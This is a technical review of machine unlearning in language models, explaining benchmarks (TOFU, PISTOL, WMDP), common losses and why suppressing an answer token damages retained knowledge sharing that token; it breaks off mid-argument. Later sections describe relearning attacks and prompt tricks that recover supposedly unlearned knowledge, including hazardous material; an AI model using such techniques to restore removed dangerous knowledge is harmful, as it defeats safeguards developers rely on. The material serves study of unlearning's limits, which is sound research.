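# The forget–utility trade-off in LLM unlearning: why suppressing an answer's output direction damages knowledge that should be kept

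## What unlearning must remove, what it must keep, and how both are measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some chosen part of its training data. Developers of large language models have several reasons to do this. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure, newspapers have sued over copyrighted articles, and developers want to remove knowledge that helps with weapons or cyberattacks. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would work, but it is far too expensive to do for every request, so researchers look for ways to edit the trained model.

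Suppose a model has learned that a fictitious author was born in Paris, and its developer must make it forget that fact. The model must still answer that the capital of France is Paris. The two facts are unrelated but share the same answer, so an edit that makes "Paris" less likely everywhere removes the first and harms the second.

The forget set holds the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, here the question about the author's birthplace and its answer. The retain set holds examples that the model must still answer correctly. The target model is the model before unlearning, trained on all the data. The oracle, which unlearning tries to match, is a model trained the same way but without the forget set. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines this goal formally as finding, among the output distributions a method can reach, the one closest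 to the oracle's. The unlearned model should therefore reveal as little as possible about the forget set and answer everything else as well as before. The field calls its performance on everything else utility.

Matching the oracle can require giving a wrong answer rather than refusing. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an unlearning method of the same name, gives the example of a question about a geology author born in Karachi. The target model correctly answers "Hina Ameen". The oracle, which was not trained on data about her, answers "Anaya Jehangir", a plausible but wrong name. By the definition above, a perfectly unlearned model would also produce some plausible wrong name. A model that replies "the name is not provided" has missed the goal, even if a developer might prefer that reply for other reasons.

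In practice, these two demands conflict, which is known as the forget–utility trade-off. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested four simple methods on two models. With a very small forget set, the models kept their utility, but a statistical test could still easily distinguish them from the oracle. With larger forget sets, the runs that came close to the oracle produced unusable models. Some models began to produce gibberish after two passes over the data, even on questions about the real world. Later methods have reduced the trade-off but not eliminated it. This applies to both output-level methods, which compute their loss on the model's output probabilities, and representation-level methods, which compute it on vectors inside the model.

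### From hidden state to token

Two unrelated facts can interfere with each other because of how a language model produces a word. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. (We assume here that "Paris" is a single token.) Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. The vector at one token position after layer ℓ is the hidden state h_ℓ. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt.

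After the last layer the model rescales that hidden state, a step called final normalisation, and compares the result, h, with every token in the vocabulary. It does so by means of the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The row for token v is its unembedding vector w_v, also called its output direction. The token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the two:

logit(v) = w_v · h

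The score is high when h points strongly along w_v, and zero when the two stand at right angles. Softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

P(v) = exp(logit(v)) / Σ_u exp(logit(u))

In a vocabulary of three tokens, suppose the prompt about France gives Paris a logit of 5, London 3 and Rome 2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 84% for Paris, 11% for London and 4% for Rome. Lowering the Paris logit by 1.5 reduces its probability to 55%, but Paris is still the top token and the model still answers correctly. If the logit falls by 1 more, London overtakes it. A retained answer can therefore lose much of its margin before the model's text changes, which will matter for measuring utility.

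Only h differs between the prompt about France and the prompt about the author. The matrix has one row for Paris, so both prompts share it.

An answer usually has several tokens, and the model appends each one to the prompt before producing the next. Kim and colleagues therefore treat every answer as a series of steps, each with a context (the question and the answer so far) and a target token. In "The author was born in Paris", only the last step contains the fact. The other steps are grammar, and an oracle would get most of them right.

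The same calculation works on a hidden state from an intermediate layer. This method is called the logit lens, and Kim and colleagues credit it to a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to h_ℓ, the hidden state at layer ℓ, and selects the token with the highest score. For the France prompt, this would typically be some other token in the first layers and Paris from some layer onward. The logit lens needs no extra training, but the remaining layers may still change the hidden state, so the top token at layer ℓ is not always the one the model outputs.

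### The test beds

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls one of them, TOFU (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning), the de facto testbed for language models. Maini and colleagues built it by having GPT-4 write 20 question–answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, for a total of 4,000 pairs. To vary the biographies, they fixed certain attributes of each author beforehand. Birthplace was one of these, so our illustrative example of an author's birth in Paris is the kind of fact a model has to forget in TOFU. The forget set is 1, 5 or 10% of the data, made up of all the questions about 2, 10 or 20 authors.

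Because the authors are invented, they don't appear in any model's pretraining data. A researcher teaches them to the model by fine-tuning, which raises Llama-2-7B's word-overlap score on questions about them from 0.36 to 0.98, and so knows exactly where the knowledge came from. Making an oracle takes only a second fine-tuning run without the forget set. However, TOFU tests the removal of knowledge that a model learned recently in a short burst of training. Maini and colleagues list as a limitation that the results may not carry over to facts from pretraining.

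TOFU also tests for damage to other knowledge with three more sets of questions, which cover the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world, in order of increasing distance from the forgotten authors. Only the first is the retain set in the narrow sense, meaning the data that methods may train on while they unlearn. The capital of France would belong to the third set, so in this setup no training directly protects it.

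The fictional authors in TOFU have few links to one another. Real data has many links between entities, so Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built PISTOL to include them, in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*. Its first dataset, which most later work uses, describes 20 sales and employment contracts among 24 companies and people, with 20 questions on each contract. The names are random strings such as "Empblq LLC". The answers are as short as possible because TOFU's full-sentence answers contain many words unrelated to the fact, which blur any score based on word overlap. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) uses the dataset partly for that reason.

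Company A has signed eight of these contracts. To forget its contract with company C, the model must lose 20 answers but keep what it has learned about A from the other seven contracts. The questions ask for the seller's and customer's names, so, as in the Paris problem, A can be the right answer both to a question from the forgotten contract and to one from a kept contract. A's name also appears in many of the questions in both groups, so we can't tell from a single PISTOL score whether shared answers or shared context caused the damage.

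Qiu and colleagues found that contracts between well-connected companies are harder to unlearn. They scored each method by its distance from the ideal of no correct answers on the forget set and only correct ones elsewhere:

Deviation Score = 100 × √(ROUGE_forget² + (1 − ROUGE_retain)²)

where ROUGE is a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Company B has seven contracts, and forgetting A–B gave a worse score than forgetting A–C in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and model that they tested. (Their text says all of them, but their own table has an exception, one method on Mistral-7B.) The widest gap was 65.6 against 29.4, for a method called Gradient Difference on Llama-2-7B. Nearly all of it comes from the forget side: the model still produced 65% of the forgotten A–B answers against 28% for A–C, while the retain scores were 0.94 and 0.92. At a fixed learning rate, then, the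 extra links showed up mainly as failure to forget and hardly at all as damage to what should stay. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) repeated the comparison with answers expanded into full sentences and also found A–C the easier of the two. Kim and colleagues test on A–C only.

According to Kim and colleagues, the third benchmark, WMDP, tests dangerous knowledge with 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The model unlearns from raw documents (biology papers, code repositories) and then answers questions that experts wrote separately, so it must do more than stop reciting the documents. WMDP has no oracle, so success means accuracy near the 25% of random guessing and an unchanged score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B, the model in their experiments, scores 43% on the cybersecurity questions,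 65% on the biosecurity questions and 59% on MMLU. WMDP is the least informative of the three benchmarks for the Paris problem, because the tokens that a method suppresses in the documents are not the tokens that the test scores.

### Forget quality

On TOFU, and in Kim and colleagues' work on PISTOL too, forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the oracle on the forget set. It starts from a quantity called the Truth Ratio. For each forget question q, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers of the same form, say "was born in Lyon", "was born in Geneva" and so on. The ratio compares how probable the model finds them:

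Truth Ratio = [average over the wrong answers a′ of P(a′ | q)^(1/|a′|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here ã is the paraphrased correct answer and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent corrects for length, because longer answers have lower probabilities. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. If the model gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong answers 0.12 on average, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests that it still favors Paris. An oracle has no basis for favoring the true birthplace over the invented alternatives, so its ratio will more often be near 1.

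The ratio for one question is weak evidence, so the benchmark collects the ratios for the whole forget set from both the unlearned model and the oracle, and compares the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. By convention, the two models are considered distinguishable if it is below 0.05, while a high value means that the test detected no difference.

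A p-value is an awkward thing to use as a score, since it depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the gap. From the formula that Maini and colleagues give, one can work out how far apart the curves may lie before the test tells the models apart at the 0.05 level:

| Forget set | Questions | Largest gap that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| PISTOL, contract A–C | 20 | about 0.43 |
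| TOFU, 1% | 40 | about 0.30 |
| TOFU, 5% | 200 | about 0.14 |
| TOFU, 10% | 400 | about 0.10 |

A model whose curve lies 0.2 away from the oracle's passes on the smallest TOFU split and fails on the other two. Kim and colleagues report that several older methods do reasonably well on the 1% split and fall to nearly zero on the 5% and 10% splits. The larger task is surely part of the reason, but the larger sample must be too. When Maini and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on different retain sets, using authors that none of the models had seen, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, so a method that scores 0.97 has probably not forgotten better than one that scores 0.80.

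Maini and colleagues point out that a model that has collapsed into gibberish can have excellent forget quality, because it gives correct and incorrect answers the same tiny probability and its Truth Ratios can then look like the oracle's. They rely on the utility score to expose such a model, which works if the model produces gibberish on other questions too. A model that produces gibberish only when asked about the forgotten authors could do well on both scores.

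### Two versions of model utility

TOFU's original utility score combines nine numbers, three for each of the three question sets outside the forget set: the probability of the correct answer, the ROUGE-L recall of the model's answer, and the Truth Ratio, reversed so that higher is better. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that reappear, in order, in the model's answer. For the questions on real authors and world facts, the probability is the correct option's share of the total probability across several choices. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, which is nine divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Maini and colleagues chose this mean because one value near zero pulls the whole score down, even if the others are high.

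The same property lets the score rise when a model gets worse. Suppose that eight of the nine numbers stand at 0.9 and the ninth, some probability term, at 0.2. The harmonic mean is 0.65. Now let unlearning lift the weak term to 0.3 and push one of the ROUGE scores down from 0.9 to 0.6. The model has lost a third of its performance on one set of questions, and the harmonic mean has gone up to 0.70. (The ordinary average falls slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80.)

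Utility can rise after unlearning even when less of the retain set can be recovered from the model. *SAGE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. When one of them, UNDIAL, was used to unlearn the 5% forget split, utility rose from the target model's 0.627 to 0.690. Extraction strength on the retain set, which measures how much trained text can still be recovered from the model, fell from 0.992 to 0.508. Utility ended higher than the target model's in 8 of the 18 combinations of method and forget split in the paper's table for Llama-3.1-8B.

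Kim and colleagues argue that the UNDIAL case should be impossible if the score measured only retained knowledge, since unlearning only removes information. That is a little too strong, because many methods keep training on the retain set during unlearning and could improve the model there. But extraction strength was cut in half in this case, so improvement is not a believable explanation. To fix the score, they leave out the probabilities and define utility as the plain average of ROUGE-L recall over the three question sets. For PISTOL, they average ROUGE-L recall over its retain set and TOFU's two real-world sets.

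This version is easier to interpret but less sensitive. Maini and colleagues had included probabilities because the probability of a correct answer can fall while it remains the top answer, as Paris did above when it went from 84% to 55%. ROUGE does not detect that drop. It can also give a high score to a wrong answer. If the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Lyon", five of the six words match and the recall is 0.83.

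### What neither version isolates

Same-token knowledge is the set of retained facts whose answers share a token with the answer to a fact to be forgotten. The shared token must be the one that states the fact, because nearly all TOFU answers share words like "the" and "author". If suppressing "Paris" as the answer about the author also weakens it as the answer about France, the damage should appear in this group first, but neither version of model utility reports the group separately.

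Damage to knowledge that should be kept can be too small to notice in an average score. On TOFU's 5% split, the retain set has 3,800 questions. Suppose the answers to 100 of them depend on a token from the forget set, and unlearning ruins all 100 completely. The retain set's ROUGE score falls by at most 0.026, and utility falls by less than 0.01 because the retain set is one of three sets in Kim and colleagues' average. Repeated runs of a single method often differ by that much. The harmonic mean hides the loss further because it combines the retain set's ROUGE score with eight other numbers.

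TOFU breaks retained knowledge down by subject. When Maini and colleagues unlearned the 5% split with Gradient Difference, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. They took this as a sign that neighbouring knowledge is entangled, which may well be true. But the world facts include the capital of France, and a loss confined to the few questions answered by "Paris" would barely have changed the overall result for that set.

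## How lowering a token's score in one context lowers it in others

The way the output layer computes token scores gives us reason to expect that suppressing an answer will damage other knowledge whose answer uses the same token, even where an average evaluation score would hide the damage. The size of the damage depends on the hidden states in the two contexts and on how strongly the unlearning method lowers the token's score.

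### Four losses

The best-known output-level methods (gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO) date from between 2022 and 2024. They are old for this field but remain the usual baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their method with three of them in September 2026.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training run backwards. Training adjusts the weights so that the log-probability of the correct answer rises, and gradient ascent adjusts them so that it falls on the forget set. With a for the forgotten answer to question q, it minimises

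L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(a | q)

The logarithm in this loss has no lower bound, so the loss has no minimum that would stop training once the model has forgotten enough. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used it on TOFU's 5% split in *Negative Preference Optimization*, they observed what they call catastrophic collapse. Utility quickly dropped to zero, forget quality improved briefly and then dropped too, and the model ended up producing gibberish.

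GradDiff (short for Gradient Difference) adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

L_GradDiff = L_GA − λ · average over the retain set of log p(a_r | q_r)

The second term leaves the push on the forget answer unchanged. It pulls only the answers in the retain set back up, with a strength set by λ, and TOFU's retain set does not include the capital of France. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work also found that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates.

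NPO, or negative preference optimisation, is Zhang, Lin and colleagues' own remedy. They started from a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the target model. Then

L_NPO = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)

This loss cannot go below zero, a point that *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also gives as the reason for its stability. Differentiating it gives the gradient of L_GA multiplied by a weight, 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely:

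| Answer's probability has fallen to | Gradient ascent, GradDiff | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| its starting value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a half | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| a hundredth | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| a ten-billionth | 1 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because a 33-token answer falls that far when the probability of each token halves. The table also shows why β matters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β goes to zero, and that for any other β it moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. With a retain term added, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half of TOFU, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

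SimNPO drops the comparison with the target model. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), which introduced it, argues that this comparison biases NPO. One can see how from the formula. The ratio r starts at 1 for every answer, so NPO at first pushes as hard on an answer the model barely knew as on one it had memorised. SimNPO looks instead at ℓ, the average log-probability per token. In the form that *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives, the loss is

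L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · average over the forget set of log σ(−βℓ − γ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and γ is an adjustable margin. The weight on the push becomes 2σ(βℓ + γ). With β = 1 and γ = 0, it starts at 0.95 for an answer whose tokens typically have probability 0.9, and at 0.18 for one whose tokens typically have probability 0.1. The averaging also keeps long answers from getting a different push merely because they are long.

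It is unclear whether SimNPO is better than NPO. *Simplicity Prevails* reports that SimNPO beat NPO on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. But when Li and colleagues tested both on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B, SimNPO got 0.18 on their forgetting score and NPO got 0.57, the same as the oracle, at almost equal utility. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on the 5% split with a 1B model, with a forget quality of 0.12 for SimNPO and 0.00 for NPO, though SimNPO kept less utility (0.55 against 0.69). Tuning probably explains much of this disagreement.

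One derivation covers all four losses because, for any one forgotten answer, they all move the weights in the same direction, down the gradient of log p(a | q). They differ in how strongly and for how long they do this, and in what else they train on at the same time.

### The gradient, and two routes to a retained answer

Take one generation step, with context x, target token t and normalised final hidden state h. From the softmax formula,

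log p(t | x) = w_t · h − log Σ_u exp(w_u · h)

The derivative of the second term with respect to h is an average of the unembedding vectors in which each token counts according to its probability. Call it w̄ = Σ_u p_u w_u. Then

gradient with respect to h: w_t − w̄

gradient with respect to w_t: (1 − p_t) h

gradient with respect to any other row w_v: −p_v h

Training follows these gradients upwards, which moves w_t towards the hidden state and every other row away from it. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) concludes from this that the training update to a token's row is a weighted sum of the hidden states that came just before that token, plus a background term common to all rows. Every training context that was followed by "Paris" has therefore helped to determine the "Paris" row.

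Unlearning steps against the gradients, which moves w_t away from h and every other row towards it. Gradient ascent starts with small steps because a well-memorised answer has p_t near 1, so the factor 1 − p_t is small. As the answer disappears, the factor grows towards 1 and stays there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use this toy calculation to explain collapse. Once the model has forgotten an example, each further step on it is about as large as the hidden state, and the weights keep drifting at a constant speed.

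Now let a retained context x_r have the same answer t, and let the method take one gradient ascent step of size η on the forget context x_f. If the output matrix is trainable, the row w_t moves by −η(1 − p_t)h_f. The retained context uses that row too, so its score for t changes by

Δlogit_r(t) = −η (1 − p_t) (h_f · h_r)

where p_t is the probability in the forget context. Nothing about the retained context enters except its hidden state. If both contexts end in t, their inner product is likely to be positive, because a state usually needs a large component along w_t for the model to answer t. Those two components multiply to a positive number. The rest of the two states can add to it or take away from it.

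A developer might hope to escape this by freezing the output matrix. Suppose the last layer adds V a to the hidden state, where V is a weight matrix and a is a vector of activations computed from the context. (This ignores the final normalisation.) By the chain rule, the gradient for V is the product of the column w_t − w̄ and the row a_f, so gradient ascent changes V by −η(w_t − w̄)a_fᵀ. Multiplying by the retained context's activations gives the shift in its hidden state, −η(a_f · a_r)(w_t − w̄), and its score for t changes by

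Δlogit_r(t) = −η (a_f · a_r) · w_t · (w_t − w̄)

The factor a_f · a_r measures how similar the two contexts are in that layer. The other factor is normally positive, because w_t overlaps with itself more than with an average that includes its competitors. Freezing the row does not prevent the interference, because the update still shifts the retained hidden state partly along w_t. Only a shift perpendicular to w_t, within the same-output plane, would leave the score for t unchanged.

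In either route, the shared token is harmless if the contexts have nothing in common, because an inner product of zero produces no change. One has to measure how similar the updates for two contexts that share a token are in trained models.

Li and colleagues use a more general version of the same calculation, taken from work on ordinary fine-tuning. In it, the change in an answer's log-probability is −η·A·K·G, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of the example being unlearned, K measures the overlap between two examples across all trainable weights, and A accounts for the softmax. They apply the formula to different answers to one prompt, but it also covers two different prompts. Both routes above are parts of K. The formula holds for small steps and assumes that K stays roughly fixed during training, which is doubtful for the runs that end in collapse.

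### A worked case

A model with two tokens, t and s, and two hidden dimensions can show the effect. Its output rows are w_t = (2, 0) and w_s = (0, 2). In the forget context, the hidden state is (2, 1), so t scores 4 and s scores 2, and the model answers t with probability 88%. In a retained context, the hidden state is (2, −1), so t scores 4 and s scores −2, and the model also answers t. Unlearning updates only the output rows, with a step size of 1.

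The factor 1 − p_t is 0.119. The forget state's inner product with itself is 5, so the forget score falls by 0.119 × 5, or about 0.60. Its inner product with the retained state is 4 − 1 = 3, so the retained score falls by 0.119 × 3, or about 0.36, which is 60% of the forget score's drop.

In another retained context, with state (1, 2), the right answer is s, not t. This state's inner product with the forget state is 4, so the same step lowers the score for t by 0.48, more than in the same-token context. The step also moves w_s towards the forget state, which raises the score for s. Both changes favour the right answer, and its probability rises from 88% to 95%. Whether an update does harm therefore depends on which token is right in the retained context, as well as on how similar the hidden states are.

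Repeating the step shows what the shape of the loss does. The first row gives the probabilities before any update:

| Steps | Forget answer, gradient ascent | Retained answer, gradient ascent | Forget answer, NPO (β = 1) | Retained answer, NPO (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 99.8% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 69% | 99.5% | 69% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 97% | 13% | 97% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 12% | 2% | 91% |

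After two steps of gradient ascent, the model no longer gives the forgotten answer and still gives the retained one, although the gap between the retained answer's score and its competitor's has shrunk from 6 to 3.4. The third step has almost no further effect on the forgotten answer, because little of it was left to remove, but it ruins the retained one. NPO avoids this because its weight has dropped to about a quarter by the third step. It still damages the retained answer at every step, with the same 5-to-3 ratio of forget to retained damage.

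The toy example is much simpler than a real language model. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and the 60% comes from hand-picked vectors. A real run updates all layers at once, includes a retain term that counteracts some of the change, and uses a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens rather than two. Some models also use the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, so changing the "Paris" row also changes how "Paris" is represented in a prompt. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's update, so a small gradient that always has the same sign still produces a nearly full-sized step.

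*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) links forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning to Adam's rescaling. Its experiments involve no unlearning, so they offer only an analogy. Han, Song and Park trained English-centred models on a new domain, mainly Korean text, and froze one group of weights at a time to see which caused the forgetting of old material. Freezing the part of the output matrix with the smallest typical gradients prevented 31–51% of the forgetting in five settings without hurting the learning of Korean. These weights belong largely to tokens that rarely appear in the new text. Every training step pushes those tokens' rows slightly away from the current hidden state, nothing pulls them back, and Adam enlarges the push. Damping Adam for the output matrix alone removed 39–68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings.

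Drift in output rows can therefore seriously damage knowledge that training wasn't meant to change. Unlearning reverses the signs of the pushes, but they are just as one-sided. In the same paper, though, output rows mattered much less when Han and colleagues fine-tuned on English instructions, whose vocabulary the models already used. Freezing the whole output matrix prevented only 2.7% of the forgetting in one Pythia model and 0.3% in a larger one. Freezing the feed-forward layers prevented 28% and 40%, but the models learned somewhat less. TOFU's forget sets are also in plain English, so if this result carries over to unlearning, changes to the late weight matrices matter more there than changes to output rows like the one for "Paris".

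### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so other tokens gain whatever "Paris" loses. A step of gradient ascent acting directly on the scores lowers the target's score by η(1 − p_t) and raises every other token's by ηp_v, so the scores of tokens that were already likely rise fastest. In the three-token example with Paris at 84%, London at 11% and Rome at 4%, a step with η = 5 lowers Paris to 60% and raises London to 32% and Rome to 8%, so London gains more than four fifths of what Paris loses.

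Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. It seems harmless or even desirable for a single token, since an oracle would also give some plausible wrong city. But when the answer is a whole sentence that states a fact, the most likely alternatives are other sentences that state the same fact. For example, one TOFU question asks in which language a fictitious author writes, and the fact to be forgotten is that she writes in English. After NPO, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's new answer was "She mainly writes in English."

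To test whether this was typical, they sampled many answers from the original Llama-3.2-1B on the 10% split, sorted them by likelihood, and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the forgotten answer. The most likely 20% were the closest. The answers produced after NPO ranked just below that group and above the middle one, and were far closer to the forgotten facts than the oracle's answers. During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of the most likely alternatives. Gradient ascent later destroyed those along with everything else, while under NPO they stayed likely to the end.

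A paraphrase of a fact about Paris usually still contains "Paris", in a slightly different context. To remove the paraphrase too, a developer has to lower the score of "Paris" again in that context, and by the derivation above, each time they do this it can also affect answers that should be kept.

Li and colleagues' own method does penalize the alternatives. Its token version replaces the single target with a mixture that gives a share λ to the model's own top candidates, q. An alternative's score then rises by η(p_v − λq_v) instead of ηp_v, and falls if λq_v is larger than p_v. (The signs in the paper's theorem are inconsistent, so this form follows from its loss.) Its sequence version samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. On TOFU's 5% split with Llama-3.1-8B, the sequence version scored 0.53 for forgetting and 0.70 for utility, against 0.49 and 0.57 for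 NPO. On the 10% split, the two were within 0.01 of each other. On WMDP, accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell from 58% to 54%, compared with 44% under NPO, and accuracy on the dangerous questions was near chance for both.

The method pushes on more answers without reducing utility, possibly because both versions divide a fixed amount of push among several targets instead of adding to it. The utility scores don't measure whether the improvement came with a loss of knowledge that uses the same tokens.

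### Penalising fewer tokens and stopping sooner

All four losses in their standard form penalise every token of the answer. For "The author was born in Paris", they lower the scores of "the", "was" and "in" as well as "Paris". The model uses the row for "in" to predict that word across a large part of English text, so changing the row puts a very large number of retained contexts at risk. The push on such words is weak at first because the model predicts them confidently, which makes 1 − p_t small. Under gradient ascent, the push gets stronger as their probabilities fall.

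In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on three models and attributed the loss of general ability to this effect. Most of this suppression also serves no purpose. Kim and colleagues found that the oracle correctly predicts 61% of the answer tokens in TOFU's 5% forget set, so suppressing those tokens moves the model away from the oracle.

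One partial remedy is weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's loss by p^α, where p is the token's current probability. The update to that token's row is then proportional to p^α(1 − p), so it shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. In Li and colleagues' test on the 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised utility to 0.70 from GradDiff's 0.55, but the forgetting score fell from 0.45 to 0.41.

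That weight depends on the model's confidence, not on a word's meaning, so "in" gets nearly the same weight as "Paris". Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, try to identify the tokens that carry the fact. They blank out all nouns in the question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token shifts. Removing the author's name should shift "Paris" a lot and "in" hardly at all. They score each token by combining this shift (weighted 0.7) with the model's uncertainty at that token (weighted 0.3). They then either penalise only the top-scoring tokens or scale every token's penalty by its score. They report better forgetting and better utility than the unselective versions of the same losses on TOFU and WMDP, with three models from three families.

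Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. It assumes that, on average, the gradients of fact-bearing tokens lie in the directions that remove the knowledge, and the gradients of all other tokens lie at right angles to those directions. Under that assumption, selecting tokens reduces noise more or less by definition. The assumption also obscures the problem with "Paris". Token selection spares "the" and "in" but still lowers the score of "Paris", which is what threatens the model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France.

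Another partial remedy is to stop earlier. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, compare the forgotten token's score with the scores of its k strongest competitors:

m = β · logit(t) − log Σ exp(β · logit(v)), summed over the k competitors v

When this margin is at or below log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), the token holds at most a share ρ of the probability within that small group. The method, MASC, penalises a token only while its margin is above this threshold, and ends the run when at most a fraction α of the forget tokens are still above it. If ρ = 0.5, α = 0.2 and an answer meets the condition on eight of its ten tokens, the probability that the model reproduces the exact wording is guaranteed to be at most 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. In the toy case, the same stopping rule with ρ = 0.5 would have ended gradient ascent after the second step, with the retained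 answer still at 97%.

Di Gennaro and colleagues report a balance between forgetting and retention on TOFU and MUSE that is competitive with older methods, in a fraction of the computing time. Across the several sizes of Qwen2.5 model they tested, forgetting was about equally good, and larger models kept more utility. But the guarantee covers only verbatim reproduction, so a paraphrase can satisfy the rule. Stopping early limits the total damage but doesn't change the 5-to-3 ratio between what the forget answer loses and what the retained answer loses.

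### How little removal the damage buys

This damage might be acceptable if the forgotten knowledge were really gone. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* by briefly fine-tuning unlearned models to see what came back. In one experiment, they trained Yi-6B to forget a set of research abstracts and computer code. At the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on the forget set (from 78.9%) and by 11.5 points on retained data (from 65.5%). For two of the other methods, one round of fine-tuning on the forget set restored accuracy on that set to about 77%.

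That test can overstate how much knowledge survived unlearning, since fine-tuning on the forget set teaches it again. Xu and colleagues therefore also relearned from retained data and from unrelated data. After mild unlearning, the models still recovered, but more slowly. The researchers also compared the models' hidden states using a similarity score that is 1 when the states keep the same arrangement relative to one another. After mild unlearning, the score stayed near 1 even though accuracy had fallen. With a learning rate ten times higher and a hundred successive unlearning requests, the arrangement in the deep layers broke up and did not fully recover, but by then the model had also lost its general abilities.

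Their explanation depends on how close a weight is to the output. To first order, a small weight change δθ alters log p(a | q) by its inner product with the gradient, and the gradient is large for weights near the logits. A slight change there can severely distort the token probabilities while the layers below still compute the same features. This shows that changes near the output would be enough to produce the pattern, but not that gradient ascent makes its changes there. The accompanying theory also treats a simple feed-forward network.

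Prompts alone can recover some of the answers. Zhang, Qian and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly before unlearning, identified the words that had mattered most to each answer, and appended an instruction to focus on them. Averaged over six methods, this recovered 51% of the answers about news articles and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books, compared with 34% and 15% for their baseline. The procedure tries many combinations of words per question, so some of the recovered answers must be correct by chance. Xu and colleagues found that such prompts no longer work on a model that has collapsed, even if fine-tuning can still restore it.

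Unlearning may damage retained answers and be easy to reverse for the same reason. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) took activations from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and found the directions along which they vary most. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many examples share them. Gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, much more than along the minor directions. The same few directions should also contribute most to inner products such as a_f · a_r, whether positive or negative. The part of an update that affects retained answers most would then be largely the part that an attacker can undo most easily.

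## The same-output plane and the argument built on it

In July 2026, Kim, Shen and colleagues offered a geometric explanation of the forget–utility trade-off in *Break the Output Geometry for Large Language Model Unlearning*, presented at a workshop on memorization at the machine learning conference ICML. As a model processes a prompt, the answer's logit builds up from layer to layer, and they find that this build-up depends more on the answer token than on the query. They also find that hidden states which produce the same token differ only at right angles to that token's unembedding vector w_t (u_k in their notation). They call the set of such states the same-output plane. They conclude that a forget input shares its "logit pathway" with every retained context that ends in the same token, so simply suppressing the logit must harm those contexts.

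### A plane and a region

The claim about the plane is partly true by definition. All hidden states that give Paris a logit of 4 satisfy w_t · h = 4. In a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions, these states form a 4,095-dimensional hyperplane, and the difference between any two of them is perpendicular to w_t.

But a model doesn't answer "Paris" because the logit is 4. It does so because no other token has a higher logit:

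w_t · h > w_v · h for every other token v

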